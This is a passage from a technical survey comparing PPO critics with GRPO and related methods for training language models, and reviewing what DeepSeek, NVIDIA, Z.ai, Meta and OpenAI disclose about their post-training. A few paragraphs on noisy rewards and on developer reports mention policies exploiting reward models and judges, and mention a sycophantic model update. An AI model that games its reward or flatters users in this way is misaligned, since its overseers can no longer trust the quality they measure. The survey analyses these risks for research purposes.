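Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers in the group. The mixing weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch the software moves it towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best, so a bad critic gets little weight. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

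### Flat predictions

A critic can correctly predict which answers will succeed and still be useless for tracking how the chance of success changes within an answer. Li, Yan and colleagues documented this problem, which they named value flattening, in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026). They took 64 answers from a PPO run on mathematics, stopped each at 19 points, and had the policy continue from every point at least 128 times to estimate its true chance of success. That chance often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

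If the earlier critic had predicted 0.5 throughout the three-sentence answer, its advantages at $\lambda = 1$ would all have been −0.5, the same as those GRPO gets from the group average. A flat critic like this gives the same result as averaging but takes as much compute as a good critic.

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same target, and the squared error splits in two:

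$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average over the answer. The last term penalises any variation. Suppose an answer succeeds and the critic predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the way, which may have been exactly right. Its loss is 0.31. A critic that said 0.5 three times would have a loss of 0.25. Over unlimited data the correct predictions would still win, because answers that pass through a hopeless-looking point usually fail. In any one batch, though, the pull is towards flatness. Neighbouring tokens make it worse, since their contexts are nearly identical and they push the critic in nearly the same direction thousands of times per answer.

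The remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with one more near the end of long answers. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. These are average scores in percent:

| Model and tests | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the critic trained at a few points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 billion, other reasoning | 56.4 | 52.0 | 59.3 |
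| 8 billion, mathematics | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| 8 billion, other reasoning | 64.9 | 64.4 | 66.4 |

The 8-point gain from deleting most of a loss function is striking, but it shrinks to 2 points on the larger model. Limiting the penalty on variation also does not fully explain the gain. Three points chosen at random limit that penalty just as much, yet they gave 36.6% in mathematics with the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Evidently it matters that the points are evenly spaced, and covering the end of the answer also helps.

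### Critics that reason before they predict

Shan and colleagues think an ordinary scalar critic has to do too much at once, because it produces its forecast in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions can't be computed this way, however large the model. Their critic is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10 for the chance of success. The prompt also gives the policy's size and recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on the policy. Without training as a critic, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

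Unlike scalar critics, these critics became more accurate with size. In one example, the forecast fell from 0.6 to 0.1 at the step where the policy wrongly discarded a valid solution. After full training runs, policies trained with these critics averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Almost nine-tenths of the lead over VC-PPO comes from two contests with 70 problems in total. Each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much compute as ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues wanted to learn what a very good critic could do and left the question of compute for later, so the result is better evidence that forecasting quality matters than that this is the right way to achieve it.

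### Batch size and the length of the task

Most of these papers compare methods at a single batch size. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest on simulated control tasks. PPO and GRPO shared the same policy objective but computed advantages differently.

Their account of the results looks at the direction of the gradient, since common optimisers largely ignore its size. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that 1 is perfect. Let $\nu$ measure how noisy a single answer's gradient is relative to that average. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine is roughly

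$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors can also lower $c$. In an invented example, PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$.

| Answers per batch | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

PPO's gradient points closer to the right direction until the batch reaches about 2,200 answers. In the control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts, the formula predicted the measured cosines closely. Noise also grew with task length. In a simulated running task, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. As this growth would suggest, the critic kept its advantage up to larger batches in longer tasks.

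The most relevant test for current work uses terminal tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model issues commands to a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests check the machine's final state. Every run took 200 updates. Scores are averages over two benchmarks, and the starting model scored 18.0%.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
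| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. On short mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 0.8 at 256, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024. PPO that relied heavily on the critic's forecasts ($\alpha = 0.1$) fell behind and never caught up.

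Compute use followed the same pattern. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. These figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the terminal runs shared. A team training only one policy would have to add those hours, bringing the small-batch PPO run to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of the 342 for GRPO.

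The terminal results come from a single training seed, so the error margins cover variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. The critics were privileged, meaning they received the hidden tests and the target state. Wei and colleagues compared them with ordinary critics only in mathematics, where average scores differed by at most 0.3 points, and the difference could be larger on terminal tasks. PPO also trained on a wider variety of tasks. At 128 attempts per update, GRPO made 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks, while PPO made one attempt at each of 128 tasks. Some of PPO's lead may come from that variety, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the critic's because it has no arm with one attempt per task and no critic.

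### One rollout per prompt, with and without a critic

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SAO, a method that builds on the critic's ability to learn from one attempt. Each attempt goes into training as soon as it finishes. The software divides the current policy's probability for each token by the one the generation engine recorded, and drops the token if the ratio is outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs. PPO's clipping would keep some of these tokens, depending on the sign of the advantage.

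The rest of the method is about keeping the critic accurate:

- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen after pretraining, because their gradients were the main source of instability.
- In agent tasks, the model's own text alternates with output from tools. The advantage calculation jumps from the end of one action to the start of the next, so that the critic never has to forecast from the middle of text the policy didn't write.
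- The critic gets much more pretraining data than usual.

The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and batches of 128 attempts, which for GRPO meant eight attempts at each of 16 prompts. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the fair comparison is with GRPO plus SAO's token filter. The table gives the model's accuracy on two sets of competition problems when using Python.

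| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| No frozen layers in the critic | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without the token filter | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| No critic; average of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with the token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 |

Every change made the results worse, but which ones mattered depended on the test. Freezing the attention layers added 6.7 points on AIME and almost nothing on BeyondAIME, while the pattern for the extra critic update was closer to the opposite. SAO and the improved GRPO performed equally well for about the first 400 steps, so a short trial would have found no difference.

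On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, SAO raised the score from 23.0% to 29.8%, and the improved GRPO raised it to 27.0%. SAO's lead is 14 faults, and Hou and colleagues give no error margin for it. They also report that SAO was part of the agentic training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, where two of them were interns. This shows that a critic is practical at that scale, but they published no comparison with another method on GLM-5.2, so we can't tell how much the critic contributed.

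NVIDIA's answer came in November 2026. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, also train asynchronously on one attempt per prompt, but without a critic. The baseline is the average reward of the whole batch. This is crude. If the batch average is 0.5, a failure on a question that the policy almost never solves gets the same −0.5 as a failure on an easy one. Two other changes keep it stable:

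- The software discards a whole attempt if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have moved too far, on average, since it was generated. Discarding single tokens by the same measure led to a collapse after about 1,200 updates.
- Every attempt has the same total weight, whatever its length. If all tokens counted equally, a failure of 3,000 tokens would outweigh a success of 1,000 three to one. When Hu and colleagues switched to that weighting partway through a run, answers grew until 45% of them hit the length limit.

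In a controlled test, one arm sampled 128 prompts once each, while the other sampled 32 prompts four times each and subtracted each prompt's average. Everything else was the same. Over 30 evaluations, the single-attempt arm was ahead by 0.4 points, less than the usual change from one evaluation to the next. Larger wins over GRPO, such as 67.1% against 60.3% for a 30-billion-parameter model with Python, come from comparisons of whole training recipes, so they can't be attributed to the baseline.

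Together the two papers weaken the claim that single-attempt training needs a critic. SAO's version without one did very badly, but its baseline came from old rewards for the same prompt, which quickly go out of date as the policy improves, whereas NVIDIA's baseline is always current. Neither team compared its method with the other's, and Hu and colleagues concede that a learned critic may assign credit better over a task with many turns.

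### With a noisy reward, once per answer

A learned reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, as in these experiments. The trade-off between bias and variance and the risk of flat predictions are therefore the same. In the worked example of an update, the three tokens' targets at $\lambda = 1$ were 1.46, 1.48 and 1.47. The KL penalty makes the targets differ, but too little for the critic to learn much about individual tokens.

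Noise in the reward changes how much a critic can save. Suppose real differences between answers to a prompt give their scores a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the judge adds independent errors with variance $s^2$. If GRPO compares one answer with the average of the other $K-1$ in its group, the difference has a variance of

$$(\sigma^2 + s^2)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

A perfect forecast from the prompt alone would remove the factor $K/(K-1)$, cutting the variance by a quarter with groups of four and by 6% with groups of 16. Better forecasts at later tokens can also remove some of $\sigma^2$. The critic can't remove $s^2$ because it can't predict the judge's random errors, so it can remove a smaller share of the total noise when the judge is noisier.

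A critic can, however, predict errors that follow a pattern, because it learns to predict the reward model's score whether or not that score is deserved. If the reward model overrates long lists of warning signs, a good critic's prediction will rise as the list grows, and PPO will credit the tokens that lengthen it. A more accurate critic could therefore speed up over-optimisation. The experiments above couldn't have detected this, because they rewarded correct sums and passed tests, which leave much less to exploit.

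The scale of the scores causes more practical trouble. Bounded predictions require a known range, which a rubric provides and a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't. The KL penalty can also push the total slightly outside the range. Scale is harder to handle with NVIDIA's batch average, because preference training compares answers to the same prompt and so doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. If headache answers score between 4 and 5 and poems between −1 and 0, using a batch average of 2 as the baseline encourages every headache answer and discourages every poem. These effects cancel out over enough samples, but they add a lot of noise. A critic can learn each prompt's typical score, while subtracting the average for a group of answers to the same prompt removes that prompt's level exactly.

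GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can magnify tiny differences between continuous scores. The division does limited harm with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of up to 16, because the standard deviation in a group with mixed results is at least 0.24. But four answers that a reward model scores at 1.50, 1.51, 1.49 and 1.50 get advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, although the differences are probably meaningless. Wei and colleagues saw GRPO fall behind for this reason in one control task with continuous rewards. Leaving out the division fixes the problem without a critic.

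Two of the 2026 studies did use an AI judge. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on open-ended prompts, with a judge of the same size marking each answer against a rubric. The policy learned faster with their critic recipe than with a group average, but eventually reached about the same reward with either. Showing the critic the rubric improved its forecasts but did not improve the policy. They describe the results using the judge's own scores, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting the judge.

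Hou and colleagues had GLM-4.7 judge short pieces of writing, and changed the rewarded style twice during the run. SAO adapted faster and settled at a higher reward than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. This is a fair test of whether a critic helps when feedback shifts over time, as users' tastes do, though the shifts were artificial and the comparison didn't include GRPO.

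*Does RLHF Scale?* used learned rewards and found little difference between PPO and GRPO, which gives less reason to keep the critic. But PPO sampled several answers per prompt there, so the comparison doesn't show how much a critic helps when there is only one.

The length of the answers may matter more than the source of the reward. A chat reply of a few hundred tokens is closer to Wei and colleagues' mathematics problems than to their terminal tasks. Based on those problems, the critic's advantage would be under a point at InstructGPT's batch size of 512, though this extrapolates from one small model with verifiable rewards. Hou and colleagues warn that SAO's results may not transfer to RLHF outside agent tasks or to shorter rollouts. An agent that works for an hour before a judge scores the outcome is much more like the terminal tasks, so a critic has more to offer there if it can learn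 to predict the judge's scores.

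## What developers disclose about their own training

People who argue about PPO often cite what large developers do, but they disagree about whether those developers dropped it years ago or never stopped using it. Public documents can settle only part of this, because a developer may train one model in several stages with different rewards and algorithms, and describe some stages more fully than others. Training for general behaviour, such as the tone and judgement of a reply about headaches, can differ from training for mathematics or agent work.

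### Learned rewards for general behaviour

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token. DeepSeek first trains a set of specialists, each by supervised fine-tuning in its own field and then by GRPO. It scores easily checked tasks with rules and test cases. For the rest, it writes rubrics for the prompts and has the policy judge the answers, using reinforcement learning to train the same network both to answer and to judge. This replaces the scalar reward model that DeepSeek previously trained on large numbers of human comparisons.

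For the headache question, one network would write the replies and then grade them against a rubric. This needs no separate reward model, and any improvement in the policy's reasoning also carries over to its grading. DeepSeek reports that the scores are very robust and that a small, varied set of human annotations is enough, but it gives no figures. The obvious risk is that a policy that wrongly treats a dose as safe will also score an answer recommending it highly. A separate judge might not share the mistake, but here correcting it depends on the small set of human annotations.

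*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on a 744-billion-parameter model, describes training general behaviour after reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent work. For this general stage, the reward combines rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models. Z.ai considers the scalar models less noisy and more efficient than the generative ones, but easier to exploit. It also uses answers written by human experts, because a policy that learns only from model-written text tends to become verbose and formulaic. The report's description of this stage does not name an algorithm.

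NVIDIA has had to keep enlarging its reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, and that reward models which reason before judging reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. NVIDIA therefore built a new reward model from the Ultra model. It can follow written principles, so when a round of RLHF leaves the policy with a weakness, the team can change the principles for the next round instead of retraining the reward model. NVIDIA also added RLHF prompts when training for instruction following and factual accuracy, to keep the policy from overfitting to the automatic checks.

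By October 2026, NVIDIA was training with verifiable and learned rewards in the same stage, sending each answer to the appropriate scorer (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). It then trained a separate version for chat, mainly by RLHF. For that version, the judge compared every answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Previously, the judge had compared the policy's own answers with one another in a ring.

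All three companies sample online and use learned rewards for general behaviour. None of them describes a critic for it.

### Preferences that arrive through a teacher

DeepSeek's previous model had a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, the company replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, the technique that recovered lost abilities in Nemotron-Cascade 2. Here it merges the specialists, who serve as teachers, into one student model. In the simplest version, the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities for each token the student writes takes the place of the advantage:

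$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose that after "Ask your" the student gives "doctor" and "pharmacist" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If the student writes "doctor", the advantage is 0.47, and if it writes "pharmacist", −0.92. The average, −0.22, is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training on these advantages brings the student closer to the teacher.

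A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the divergence between the model and its teacher, and DeepSeek found that this noise often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore computes the divergence over the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, for more than ten teachers. Storing all the probabilities would take too much space, so the software stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities as needed. NVIDIA and Z.ai use the single-token estimate.

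Distillation samples online but uses neither a reward model nor a critic, so the student learns human preferences only through a teacher that has already learned them. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the chat teacher supplied the signal for 20% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 30% in the second. That comes to about 15,000 answers, based on the batch sizes and step counts. Whether the released model uses RLHF is therefore ambiguous, because Super had some RLHF itself and received more of its effects from the teacher. The smaller Lightning model skipped distillation.

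The companies give different reasons for their order of training. DeepSeek holds that mixed reinforcement learning often degrades performance. But in *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026), NVIDIA trained on a single mixture of all its verifiable tasks except long software-engineering ones, because it found that mixing them helps prevent individual skills from regressing. RLHF followed as a separate stage. Z.ai trained on reasoning, agent work and general behaviour in sequence, then used distillation to recover skills that the later stages had eroded. Since the models and data differ, these accounts don't establish which order is best.

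While developing Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found that teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well in distillation. It attributes this to the student's answers being unlike such a teacher's training data, which makes the teacher's probabilities a poor guide. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's data reduced the problem. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained the teachers from the student's checkpoint, which should also help.

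### Reasoning, agents and Z.ai's critic

For reasoning, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty. It drew 32 answers per question and dropped any token whose probabilities in the training and generation engines differed by more than a factor of two. NVIDIA also used GRPO for Nemotron 3.5's agent teacher, with 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks and up to two hours per attempt.

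Z.ai then switched to SAO, the single-attempt method with a critic, to train GLM-5.2 for agent work. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the tasks were so long that Z.ai split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group. Hou and colleagues give a different reason in their paper on SAO: a group has to wait for its slowest attempt. Both reasons may have mattered. The article calls the new method PPO. SAO uses PPO's critic and advantage calculation but replaces PPO's clipping with its own token filter.

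Even a developer that publishes its model's weights may disclose little about its training. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for Z.ai's next release, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from later training. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, for example. Yet the card names no training algorithm, and it cites only the technical report for GLM-5, which predates the switch to a critic. The news site SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built the training system for GLM-5.3 on SAO. If so, both versions used a critic, and the improvement between them is not evidence that a critic helps.

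### Meta's two changes of method

Meta's Llama models show that practice has not moved in one direction. For most of its work on the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the policy is trained on that answer with supervised fine-tuning. Meta added PPO only in the last round. Its researchers reported that many of them had initially preferred supervised data, but that reinforcement learning proved highly effective for its cost and time.

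A year later, Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had replaced PPO with DPO. It wanted a simple procedure and considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. Meta had also tried PPO on these models and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

For Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO's critic and continuous sampling but kept a learned reward and fairly recent data. It trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning. It repeated the whole procedure six times, mainly using recent preference data collected with the best models from earlier rounds.

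Meta returned to online reinforcement learning with Llama 4 in April 2025, using it after a light round of supervised fine-tuning and before a light round of DPO. Meta said that too much supervised fine-tuning and DPO had constrained the model and limited what it could explore during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics. It kept DPO to fix odd cases in the quality of the model's answers. Meta therefore returned to online reinforcement learning mainly to improve reasoning, whereas a year earlier it had chosen DPO for its lower compute requirements, stability and instruction following. Meta did not name the online algorithm or mention a critic, so Llama 4 can't be counted as a return to PPO.

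### The record by developer

"Not disclosed" in the table refers only to the source in that row. The developer may have given the detail elsewhere.

| Developer and training | Online sampling | Learned reward | Critic | Named algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 specialists | Yes | Yes, where no simple check exists | No | GRPO | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 shared stage | Yes | Yes, alongside verifiable rewards | No | GRPO | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
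| Z.ai, GLM-5 reasoning | Yes | Judge models for some tasks | No | GRPO variant | *GLM-5* |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 general behaviour | Yes | Yes, alongside rules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | *GLM-5* |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 agent work | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes | SAO | Hou and colleagues |
| Meta, Llama 2 chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | PPO, after rejection sampling | Llama 2 report, 2023 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | In rounds | Yes, to select answers | No | DPO | Llama 3 report, 2024 |
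| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | DPO only; online algorithm not disclosed | Meta's announcement, 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, 2025 |

The table has no row for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Alibaba's Qwen team, but this doesn't mean they disclose nothing. Their research papers discussed in earlier sections can't be used to fill in a row, because a laboratory may publish an experiment with one method and train its products with another. The Google DeepMind study that needed fewer labels because it collected them during training doesn't show how the company trains Gemini 4, and the Qwen team's search for stable settings doesn't show how Qwen's chat models learn their style of response.

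Disclosures also go out of date. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, and Anthropic retrained its reward models on fresh comparisons that year, but this doesn't establish how GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 was trained. Meta changed its method twice in less than two years, and Z.ai added a critic within months of releasing GLM-5, so guesses based on their previous reports would have been wrong each time.

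Outsiders can't work out the algorithm from a model's behaviour, because a bad reward can produce flattering answers under PPO, GRPO or DPO. In its accounts of its two reward failures, OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the signals it used but almost nothing about the algorithm that optimised them. A company's statement that it uses "reinforcement learning from human feedback" also reveals almost nothing about the critic.

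### Is PPO obsolete in production?

The claim that PPO is obsolete is accurate only if PPO means the complete method, with online sampling, a learned reward model, a critic and PPO's own clipping. In the table, the last confirmed use of that method for general behaviour is Llama 2, in 2023. The reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA show that developers can train very large models without it.

Developers still use parts of the method. The critic has returned in at least one large production model, GLM-5.2, for long agent tasks. PPO's clipping remains common. GRPO uses it, and NVIDIA applies it in Nemotron 3 Ultra even during distillation, where there is no reward to maximise. Learned rewards are still standard for general behaviour, though they increasingly come from judge models that write out an assessment.

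The opposite claim, that large production systems keep PPO with a learned reward model, is also too strong. The table supports it for online sampling and learned rewards, but contains no current system that combines a learned reward with a critic for general behaviour. Closed developers may well run one, but the fact that they don't disclose their algorithms isn't evidence either way.

Counting rows would overstate the case for GRPO too, because these developers did not choose their methods independently. Most of the detailed reports come from companies that release their weights and borrow from each other. NVIDIA and Z.ai both use IcePop, a published method for filtering out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and inference engines, and NVIDIA generated much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning data with DeepSeek-V4. A method can spread this way because its software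 is available and it is certain to save memory, even if nobody has compared it with a well-tuned critic at that scale. Meta's Llama 3 report is unusual in stating that the company tried PPO on its own models and preferred another method, but that comparison predates the fixes to the critic made in 2025 and 2026.
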